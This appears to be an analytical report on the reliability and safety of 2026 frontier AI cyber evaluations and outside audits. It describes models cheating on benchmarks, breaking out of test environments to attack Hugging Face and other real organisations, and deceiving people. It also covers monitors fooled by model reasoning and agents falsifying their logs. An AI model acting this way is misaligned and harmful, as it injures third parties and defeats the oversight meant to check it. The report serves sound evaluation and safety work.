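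These figures count attempts to cheat, and a failed attempt does not raise a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how much cheating can inflate results by giving 22 models the same 23 tasks from Cybench. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so about 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high.

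"Cheating" is a slightly harsh word for this result, because the models had web search and, in this part of the study, were not told to avoid looking up the answers. Still, a developer that published 41.5 per cent as a measure of hacking skill would mislead its readers. The lower figure may slightly understate the models' skill, since a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it.

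Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Under the strictest warning, which threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with a cheating attempt fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier government audit, which found cheating in 0.3 per cent of Cybench logs. The nearest equivalent in the Dreadnode study is about 15 per cent, or 78 passes in 506 attempts. Both figures could be right, because the audit covered older models and the Dreadnode study gave its models convenient web tools. Evaluators can't safely use the cheating rate from one test to correct the score on another.

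Some models cheat far more than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the high end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

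The scenarios were ordinary tasks, such as freeing up storage space, so the percentages do not apply directly to cyber tests. But differences this large could easily change a ranking. Suppose two models can each solve 30 of 100 tasks honestly, and every task has a loophole. If the first model never uses the loopholes and the second uses them on half of the remaining 70 tasks, the first scores 30 and the second scores 65.

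Models from the same developer can also differ. Faisal gives 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, although the confidence interval for the newer model runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### What a reader of transcripts can catch

Asking a model whether it cheated is an easy but unreliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some that admitted it said that the rules allowed it. They may have misunderstood the rules, but either way, a tester who relied on the models' answers would have recorded many false passes.

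A model's written reasoning is more useful but still incomplete. The models often cheated without writing anything about it. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. OpenAI's own staff would have had that access, so a developer's staff may see more than outside testers.

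AISI therefore used another language model to examine each run, including the actions, and checked that model's performance against examples people had already identified. It describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. For its published capability results, AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand and know of no case where cheating inflated a score. No tester can say much more than this, because reviewers cannot count the cases they miss.

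Outside testers often lack the time for this work. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR is an independent tester.

Preparing records for an outside reviewer seems to make a company more thorough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic discovered that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth case. Anthropic found the mistake itself, but might not have done so without the outside review.

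Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. An outside team could not read that many by hand, so it would have to trust similar software.

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human readers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and proposes building shortcuts into the tasks so that the test automatically records when a model takes one. This is a good way to compare models' tendency to take shortcuts, but it cannot detect shortcuts the designer did not think of.

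### Leaked answers and broken tasks

Government testers make mistakes with their own tasks too. In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search its old test logs and had people confirm the cases of successful cheating. It found that it had accidentally left the answer to one Cybench task in a file that models could open. Two OpenAI models had also solved Cybench tasks with answers from the internet, GPT-5 three times and o3 once.

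Other tasks were badly designed. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, several models passed tasks without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. Models from different developers found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests the tasks were at fault. A second organisation running the same benchmark would have got the same inflated scores, but someone reading the transcripts could see that the models had not used the intended flaws.

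Transcripts help less when a model learned the answer in training. It may produce the right solution quickly, and a reader may not be able to tell whether it remembered the solution or worked it out. An outside tester with new, private tasks has a much better chance of exposing the problem, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench with more recent flaws.

A test can also have no prepared answer, as in the Zero Energy tests that AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports. But the designers could not be sure in advance that the task was solvable. If both Astra models had failed, AISI would have struggled to tell whether the models were weak or the task was impossible.

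Faults in a test can also lower a score. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that no model could solve it. One model kept trying to cheat, which AISI discovered when the attempts set off a security alert. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would have mistaken the model's failure for a lack of skill.

The longer paper behind the Dreadnode study, also called *Every Model Cheats* (2026), reports a similar problem with xAI's Grok 4.20. Under one set of instructions, the model ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages, and in 13 it never used a tool. The researchers excluded the whole set because it contained no valid attempts. Without the transcripts, Grok would have seemed very bad at hacking, when in fact it had barely attempted the tasks.

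A single fault can noticeably change the score in a small test. If AISI had counted GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy as a failure, the model's success rate would have been 92 per cent instead of 100.

### When the tester does not try hard enough

Weak elicitation is probably the hardest error to rule out, because a better prompt or a larger token budget might always have changed the result. Developers have an advantage, since they know the model well and can give it as much computing power as they like. But a company that wants to release a model has little commercial reason, once it has a low score, to try for a higher one.

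Outside testers have the opposite problem. Some told Axios they were getting far less time with models before release, and its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reports that soaring computing costs are squeezing them. An independent score from a rushed test may well be lower than the developer's own, and it would be a mistake to assume it is more reliable.

Someone reading the transcripts can catch part of this error. If a run ended while the model was still making progress, they can tell that the budget was too small. Only further testing can show what the model would have done with better tools.

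An example with invented numbers shows how much a second test can add. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A harmless model always fails the test, and a dangerous one fails 30 per cent of the time because of weak elicitation. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.80), or about 7 per cent. If a second tester with the same error rate also sees it fail, and the two testers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

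But if the second tester uses the same prompts, tools and budget, and so misses exactly the same things, the chance stays at 7 per cent. An outside test is therefore most useful when it differs from the developer's. This is a drawback of shared infrastructure, because the common procedures that make scores comparable also make testers more likely to miss the same things. It strengthens the case for adding separate tests to any common core.

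### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes a test a weaker guide to what a model would do in real use, whoever runs the test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

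The figure comes from an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave rather than its cyber capability, so it does not show that Mythos 5.2 hacks less well when it suspects a test. However, cyber tests are rarely hard to recognise. A model working on a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, has fairly obvious grounds for thinking it is in an exercise.

Anthropic measured something narrower in its own audit of the same model. It used tools that examine the model's internal activity to find the share of transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. That share was 43 per cent, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

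A cyber score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model thought it was being tested. If the model deliberately holds back because it suspects a test of dangerous abilities, its score will be too low. If it decides that the targets are imaginary, it may attack more freely than it would in real use. The score might then measure its ability well but be a poor predictor of its behaviour outside the test.

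There is some evidence of the second problem. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

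A tester cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that nothing was real, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a failure. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in the replays, but the government institute AISI and the developer Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Changing which of them runs the test will not resolve the disagreement if they cannot resolve it after studying the same incident.

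More realistic tests might help, and so might searching inside the model for signs of evaluation awareness. Developers are better placed to do that search, because it requires deeper access than most outsiders get, but it doesn't fully solve the problem even for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

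### When the score is right and the conclusion is wrong

Even a test with none of these errors can fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the University of California, Berkeley paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues found that many thresholds relied only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and had weak links to evidence.

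Meta's framework has a threshold for taking over a corporate network, and the ability it lists there is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional. A model could do that and still fail to navigate a real network. The software company Magic has a more precise threshold, which includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days by at least a factor of ten. But a pass rate does not measure cost, so Magic would need a different kind of test.

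Finding this problem requires permission to question the threshold itself, which many outside evaluators do not have. An outside tester who ran Meta's challenges perfectly would still miss it, as would someone who read every transcript.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks, which link separate probabilities and update them together as evidence arrives. In a phishing case, for example, one estimate might cover how convincing a model's messages are and another how many the filters stop. A new test score would change the first estimate, and the network would recalculate the risk of a successful attack. Many of the inputs would still be guesses, particularly those about attackers' behaviour. But a developer would have to write its guesses down, and an outsider who disagreed with the conclusion could point to the number that seemed wrong.

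## How secure the testing environments are

A cyber test can produce an accurate score and still harm people outside it. In 2026, models acted against real people and companies during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to isolate them. Anthropic's test environments, supplied by the contractor Irregular, had internet access by mistake. AISI had deliberately given its models internet access.

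### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident that occurred while it was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI described the environment as highly isolated. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal service. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber filters. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the problems.

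The first signs came two months earlier, during training, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. In May, agents that could not get the files they needed began using the package service to leave one another messages. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team saw examples of both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

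A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and replaced it with a more restricted version. The people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

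Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their tasks. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private files belonging to CyberGym, another cyber benchmark, and used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

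Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about a different set of actions, aimed at OpenAI's systems, prompted an investigation. By 20 July the two companies had found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

The benchmark seems to have encouraged this behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

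Removing impossible tasks would help, but, as with Zero Energy, testers cannot always tell them from tasks that are merely too hard for current models.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had mostly used it on its staff's coding agents and was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, though it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened. An alarm also achieves little if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did after the alert of 27 June.

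### Anthropic's models in Irregular's environments

On 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It quickly found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

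All six runs used capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, which neither company knew. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between them.

Four of the six runs attacked the same company because its name matched the fictional target's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known website. The instructions gave the target's address inside the simulation but did not tell Claude to stay there.

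In those four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. According to a later summary by Anthropic, the model also deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and exposed a security company's credentials. In the sixth run, an internal research model went through about 9,000 possible targets before breaking into one company's application.

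Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months. This brought the total to seven runs. Irregular says the scenario with the real company's name also affected other customers.

### AISI's models on the open internet

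AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, in which AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

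In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that alert people, rather than technical barriers, stopped them.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test itself.

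AISI had already given containment a lot of thought. Its listed publications from the preceding months include a benchmark of whether agents can escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and an exercise in which frontier models searched its own research platform for weaknesses. In another study, an agent inside a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it. But this work was mostly about escape, and in July no agent needed to escape because AISI had allowed open internet access. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

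As at OpenAI, some tasks were faulty. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task. Such mistakes cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, in environments that Irregular built | AISI |
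| Intended containment | No direct internet access; packages available through an internal service | No internet access | Separation from AISI's other systems; internet access allowed |
| What failed | Models broke the isolation, and staff let tests continue after early warnings | Both firms wrongly believed the connection was closed | AISI set too few limits on what models could do online |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts | AISI's security team |
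| Time from first harm or attempt to discovery | Nine days from the break-in until OpenAI identified its own models | About seven months for the oldest case | Three days |
| Harm | Intruders in Hugging Face's systems; stolen credentials, data and code | Access to real systems in seven runs; exposed credentials and data | None found, though some actions had limited real effects |
| Main changes | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, clearer authority to stop a test | Live monitoring, requirements for outside partners, more checks of each set-up | Limits on internet access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

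### Why the incident rates cannot be compared

Anthropic and AISI counted different things, so their figures do not show whose testing is more dangerous. Anthropic counted six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI counted ten out of 122, or about one in 12, which is a rate nearly 2,000 times as high.

Anthropic's total includes every run in which it thought Claude could have got online, across many kinds of test, whereas AISI's consists of repeated attempts at one difficult challenge. A fairer comparison would count only the runs of the three faulty scenarios, but Anthropic's July report does not give their number. If there had been 100, for example, the rate would have been 6 per cent, close to AISI's 8 per cent.

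Anthropic also counted only runs in which a model got into a real system, whereas AISI included failed attempts. For example, a model's failed attempt to deceive a stranger would count only towards AISI's figure.

The overall rate of unsanctioned action also depends on which models AISI tested. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Without Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been about one in 79. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

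Even the lower rate is not very reassuring for a company that does a lot of testing. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release. At a rate of one in 23,500 runs, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 35 per cent chance of producing at least one incident.

### Operational failures or misaligned models

Anthropic's July report described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Claude had orders to attack, and Anthropic had told it that nothing it could reach was real, so the incidents were mostly Anthropic's fault.

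Irregular took a similar view. The real website had such poor security that most frontier models could have broken into it, so Irregular did not think the incident revealed anything notable about a particular model's capabilities or behaviour. This is convincing on capabilities but much less so on behaviour, because poor security doesn't explain why a model that had recognised a real company went ahead.

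In September, after a closer look, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

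The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the events that led up to them. These copies were much more likely to conclude the system was real. Anthropic therefore thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let it continue. The company calls the second fault recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

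The September findings also weakened the most hopeful part of the July report. The internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might be behaving better. When researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the run, it usually carried on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The results for Opus 4.7 were more encouraging, because it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

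OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned but describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own findings cast doubt on this description. Agents had been getting round restrictions since May, in training tasks unrelated to hacking. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it, and this behaviour increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the prototype. METR, which investigated separately with Redwood Research, describes agents coordinating an attack over several days.

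AISI now treats its own incident as an alignment failure as well, although its first report stressed that AISI's choices had helped make the behaviour possible. The problem will not necessarily disappear with newer models. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Both explanations seem right, because each incident required a fault in the set-up and a model that would exploit it. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. They also would not have happened if Claude had stopped at the first good evidence that its targets were real.

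The explanation still affects who has to act. If the failure was operational, the tester can fix the network and keep using the same model. If the model was misaligned, the developer has to change how it trains the model, and customers have more reason to worry. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the operational explanation, which makes Anthropic's change of mind more credible.

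However, the dispute matters less for the security of the tests than it might seem. Testers run many of these evaluations because they do not yet know what a model will do, so they can hardly rely on its good behaviour to contain it.

### Realism against containment

A cyber test would be safest on a sealed network with all the model's usual safeguards on, but it would then be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it can miss the threat it is meant to measure. The tests of GPT-6 Astra offer some support for this. OpenAI's browser test, which gave the model web access, produced more alarming results than Irregular's tests without it, although the targets were also different.

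But testers can often provide what a model needs without giving it full internet access. AISI's models needed to download tools, which a tester could copy into the environment beforehand. A tester could also allow connections only to a short list of approved sites. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. OpenAI's environment allowed only limited access to software packages, and its models still got out.

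Better instructions are easier to provide. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had made clear which systems were part of the exercise. Real attackers have no such limits on which systems they can attack, but a tester who wants to measure skill against a particular target loses very little by adding them. However, the Dreadnode study found that instructions alone do not restrain every model.

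OpenAI found a much larger effect when it tested models with the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding product. In early experiments, these cut the rate at which models compromised systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. But if they also made a model less persistent at the legitimate part of the task, using them in every test would make its score too low, and an attacker might find a way around them.

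Testers can also watch the model as it works. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra during the browser test, but this supervision would be impractical for routine testing. Irregular usually has two or three days to complete an evaluation. If it ran 1,000 ten-hour simulations in three days, about 140 would be in progress at any moment. The Claude incidents occurred in runs lasting 10 to 34 hours, and Irregular says that trouble usually began late, after hundreds of steps.

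Automated monitoring is prone to false alarms, because a model doing what a cyber test asks looks like an intruder. If a monitor caught every real incident and raised a false alarm in only 1 per cent of harmless runs, it would have raised about 1,416 alarms on Anthropic's 141,006 runs, and only six would have been real. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

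Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled. Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the old transcripts, and those that review runs afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's persuasive argument that nothing was real. Monitors that can block an action as it happens did better.

Monitoring the boundary of a test may be easier than monitoring the model's behaviour inside it, because attacks on simulated servers are normal in a cyber test, while a connection to an unapproved address is abnormal however the model explains it. AISI discovered its incident because data was leaving a test system. Boundary monitoring works best when the environment is nearly sealed, because a model with free use of the internet makes too many legitimate connections for suspicious ones to stand out.

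A tester could do most of its testing offline and allow internet access only for a few closely supervised runs where realism matters most. But a few runs provide little evidence about rare behaviour, including the kind that caused these incidents.

### What the organisations changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing, after work supported by the National Cyber Security Centre. Models no longer have internet access by default, and staff have to justify granting it. AISI can flag or block a model's actions during a test, and it has added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

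OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, while AISI's most demanding cyber tests were paused, and AISI did not publish its Zero Energy results until December. The pause may not explain the whole delay, but weak containment can clearly leave the public without outside evidence when it is most useful.

OpenAI shut down the prototype and related models by 23 July, except for one overlooked version that it stopped on 29 July. It now requires high-risk tests to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single failure should not let a model out. The most serious alerts from its extended monitoring now go to staff at any hour, under the 30-minute rule described earlier.

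OpenAI was still developing some of the other measures when it published its report. One would automatically end a test if nobody responded to an alert, and another would set out which behaviour staff must report and who can order a stop. The second addresses the mistakes of May and June most directly, because OpenAI's staff had the information they needed but did not treat it as an emergency.

Anthropic has added live monitoring and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately faulty challenge that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will stop or break them. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly in roughly 30 per cent of cases, which is still too often for testers to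 rely on a model to stop.

Irregular disabled the faulty scenario, expanded its manual reviews, and formed a team to question its assumptions about containment. It plans to agree the details of each set-up more clearly with its customers, and it wants to recheck invented names before every run, because someone may have registered a matching website since the previous run. It also promised a public white paper on best practice, including standards for internet access, but gave no date.

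Governments have also begun to publish advice. Australia's cyber security agency has issued *Securing AI testing environments*, adding to the American guidance from October. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI observes that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. It wants to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

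### Evaluators as targets

A test environment also has to keep out intruders, who may want an evaluator's AI credits or access to its systems. In 2026, thieves used a stolen METR API key to consume credits worth about $600,000, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). Attackers also probed METR's systems later that year.

The stolen key worked only for models that were already public, so the damage was mainly financial. A key to an unreleased model without its cyber filters would be far more dangerous, and some evaluators need that kind of access. An evaluator may be much smaller than the developer whose model it is testing and have less money to spend on security, so a thief might prefer to attack the evaluator.

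One evaluator's tests can also harm another evaluator. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs. During an outside alignment evaluation, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. They got no private data, but the events came after OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all published accounts of their own failures. They also happened in a test of alignment rather than hacking, so containment rules that covered only cyber tests would not have applied.

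### What the failures mean for the three views

The case for self-audits relies heavily on developers seeing more than outsiders and acting sooner. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July, but Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down nearly all the models involved within days, which no outside auditor could have done. This is a good reason for developers to keep the power to stop a test.

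The case for letting developers decide alone whether a test is safe to run is weak. A developer hurrying to finish its tests gets most of the benefit from a risky set-up, while strangers may suffer much of the harm. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and neither did the organisations that Claude attacked.

This does little to support the case for outside audits, because AISI is independent of the developers and also had an incident. Each new evaluator with access to a model without its filters adds a place where containment can fail. A law that required several outside tests of each model but set no security standard for the testers could make incidents more common.

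Containment may be one of the easier things for an external standard to cover. Experts disagree about how much uplift is too much, but an inspector can check whether a machine has internet access, whether the monitors are running, and whether someone on duty has the authority to stop the test. Trying to connect to the internet from inside Irregular's environments would probably have exposed the mistake before any model used them.

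Such an inspection would have helped less in the other cases. It could have found that OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running, but not the unknown software flaw that let the agents out. AISI's set-up would have passed any inspection that only compared it with AISI's plan, because the plan allowed open internet access. A useful standard would therefore have to specify which arrangements are acceptable, as well as require checks that testers follow their own plans.

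A fault in shared infrastructure affects every user, as Irregular's customers found, although withdrawing the faulty scenario also protected all of them at once. A shared range could probably have better security than a small evaluator could afford alone, but someone other than its builder would need to inspect it regularly, since every customer might otherwise assume that another had checked it.

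The incidents are a better argument for sharing warnings. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but Anthropic had no public reason to search its records until 21 July. An earlier warning might have led it to find the open connection up to eight weeks sooner. Irregular waited until the customers concerned had made their own statements before publishing its account, which was considerate to them but unhelpful to other testers.

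AISI's agents began to act against real people four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed that models had broken out of a closed environment. AISI's environment was open, so the warning may not have seemed to apply. The disclosure would have been relevant to both kinds of environment if it had also described how agents that could not solve a task looked for help outside it.

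## How much outside evaluators are allowed to see and say

Most of what the public knows about the failures of 2026 comes from the organisations that had them. The main exception is METR and a Redwood Research contractor's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI decided whether that investigation would happen, which dates it covered, and which non-public facts the investigators could publish. An outside evaluator can reach its own conclusions and still depend on the developer for nearly all its evidence.

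### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI originally planned to have the three investigators on site for two days at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps. By the end, METR had about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

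The extra visits helped. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that a label they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. A fourth visit might have cleared up other misunderstandings.

Each investigator would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day to cover them all on site, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated were also unreliable, because an agent had falsified some of its recorded actions, though only on a small scale.

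OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. So METR could explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's staff failed to act on the warnings in May or took so long to identify their own models. Those questions matter at least as much as the agents' behaviour to anyone deciding whether OpenAI can run such tests safely.

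OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

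METR took no payment for its investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits to carry it out. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire audit would cost at their lowest level of assurance. Few evaluators could easily replace such credits if a developer refused to provide them.

METR was also under pressure because it relies on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that this pressure affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, and readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

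The investigators still consider the exercise an "excellent precedent", because OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry and gave them more data when they asked. That seems fair, since most companies have never allowed anything similar. But other developers may also treat OpenAI's restrictions as a precedent. Arnold and Llerena object that everyone who examined the incident needed OpenAI's consent, and this objection applies however generous the company was.

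### How the terms vary

METR did its other work in 2026 on quite different terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

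In October, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this assessment, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the assessment's staffing and length.

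| Engagement | What METR could see | Time | Scope | Payment | What the developer could remove or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models, their reasoning, and non-public evidence | One-month assessment window | Agents causing harm inside the companies | No fee; free tokens | Non-public evidence |
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Transcripts with raw reasoning, agents' messages, and staff | Six days on site | Agents' behaviour, 26 June to 13 July | No fee; about $400,000 in credits | Non-public information |
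| Mythos 5.1 before release, Anthropic | The model and its reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Ten business days of API access | Ability to do AI research | No fee | The text, subject to METR's approval |
| October review, Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Lightweight review | One section, on misalignment | No fee, under METR's usual policy | Any part of the review, or all of it |
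| November assessment, Anthropic | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks, with about 2.5 full-time staff | How far AI was speeding up research | No fee; free tokens | Non-public information, with METR free to say so |

The November assessment took roughly 140 working days of METR's time. The three investigators at OpenAI had at most 18 working days in total on the company's premises. Saying only that METR "independently assessed" both companies would hide this difference.

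Anthropic's formal powers were a poor guide to how it used them. It had the most sweeping power in October, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during its review. In November it had a narrower power and used it heavily.

### What a second reader found

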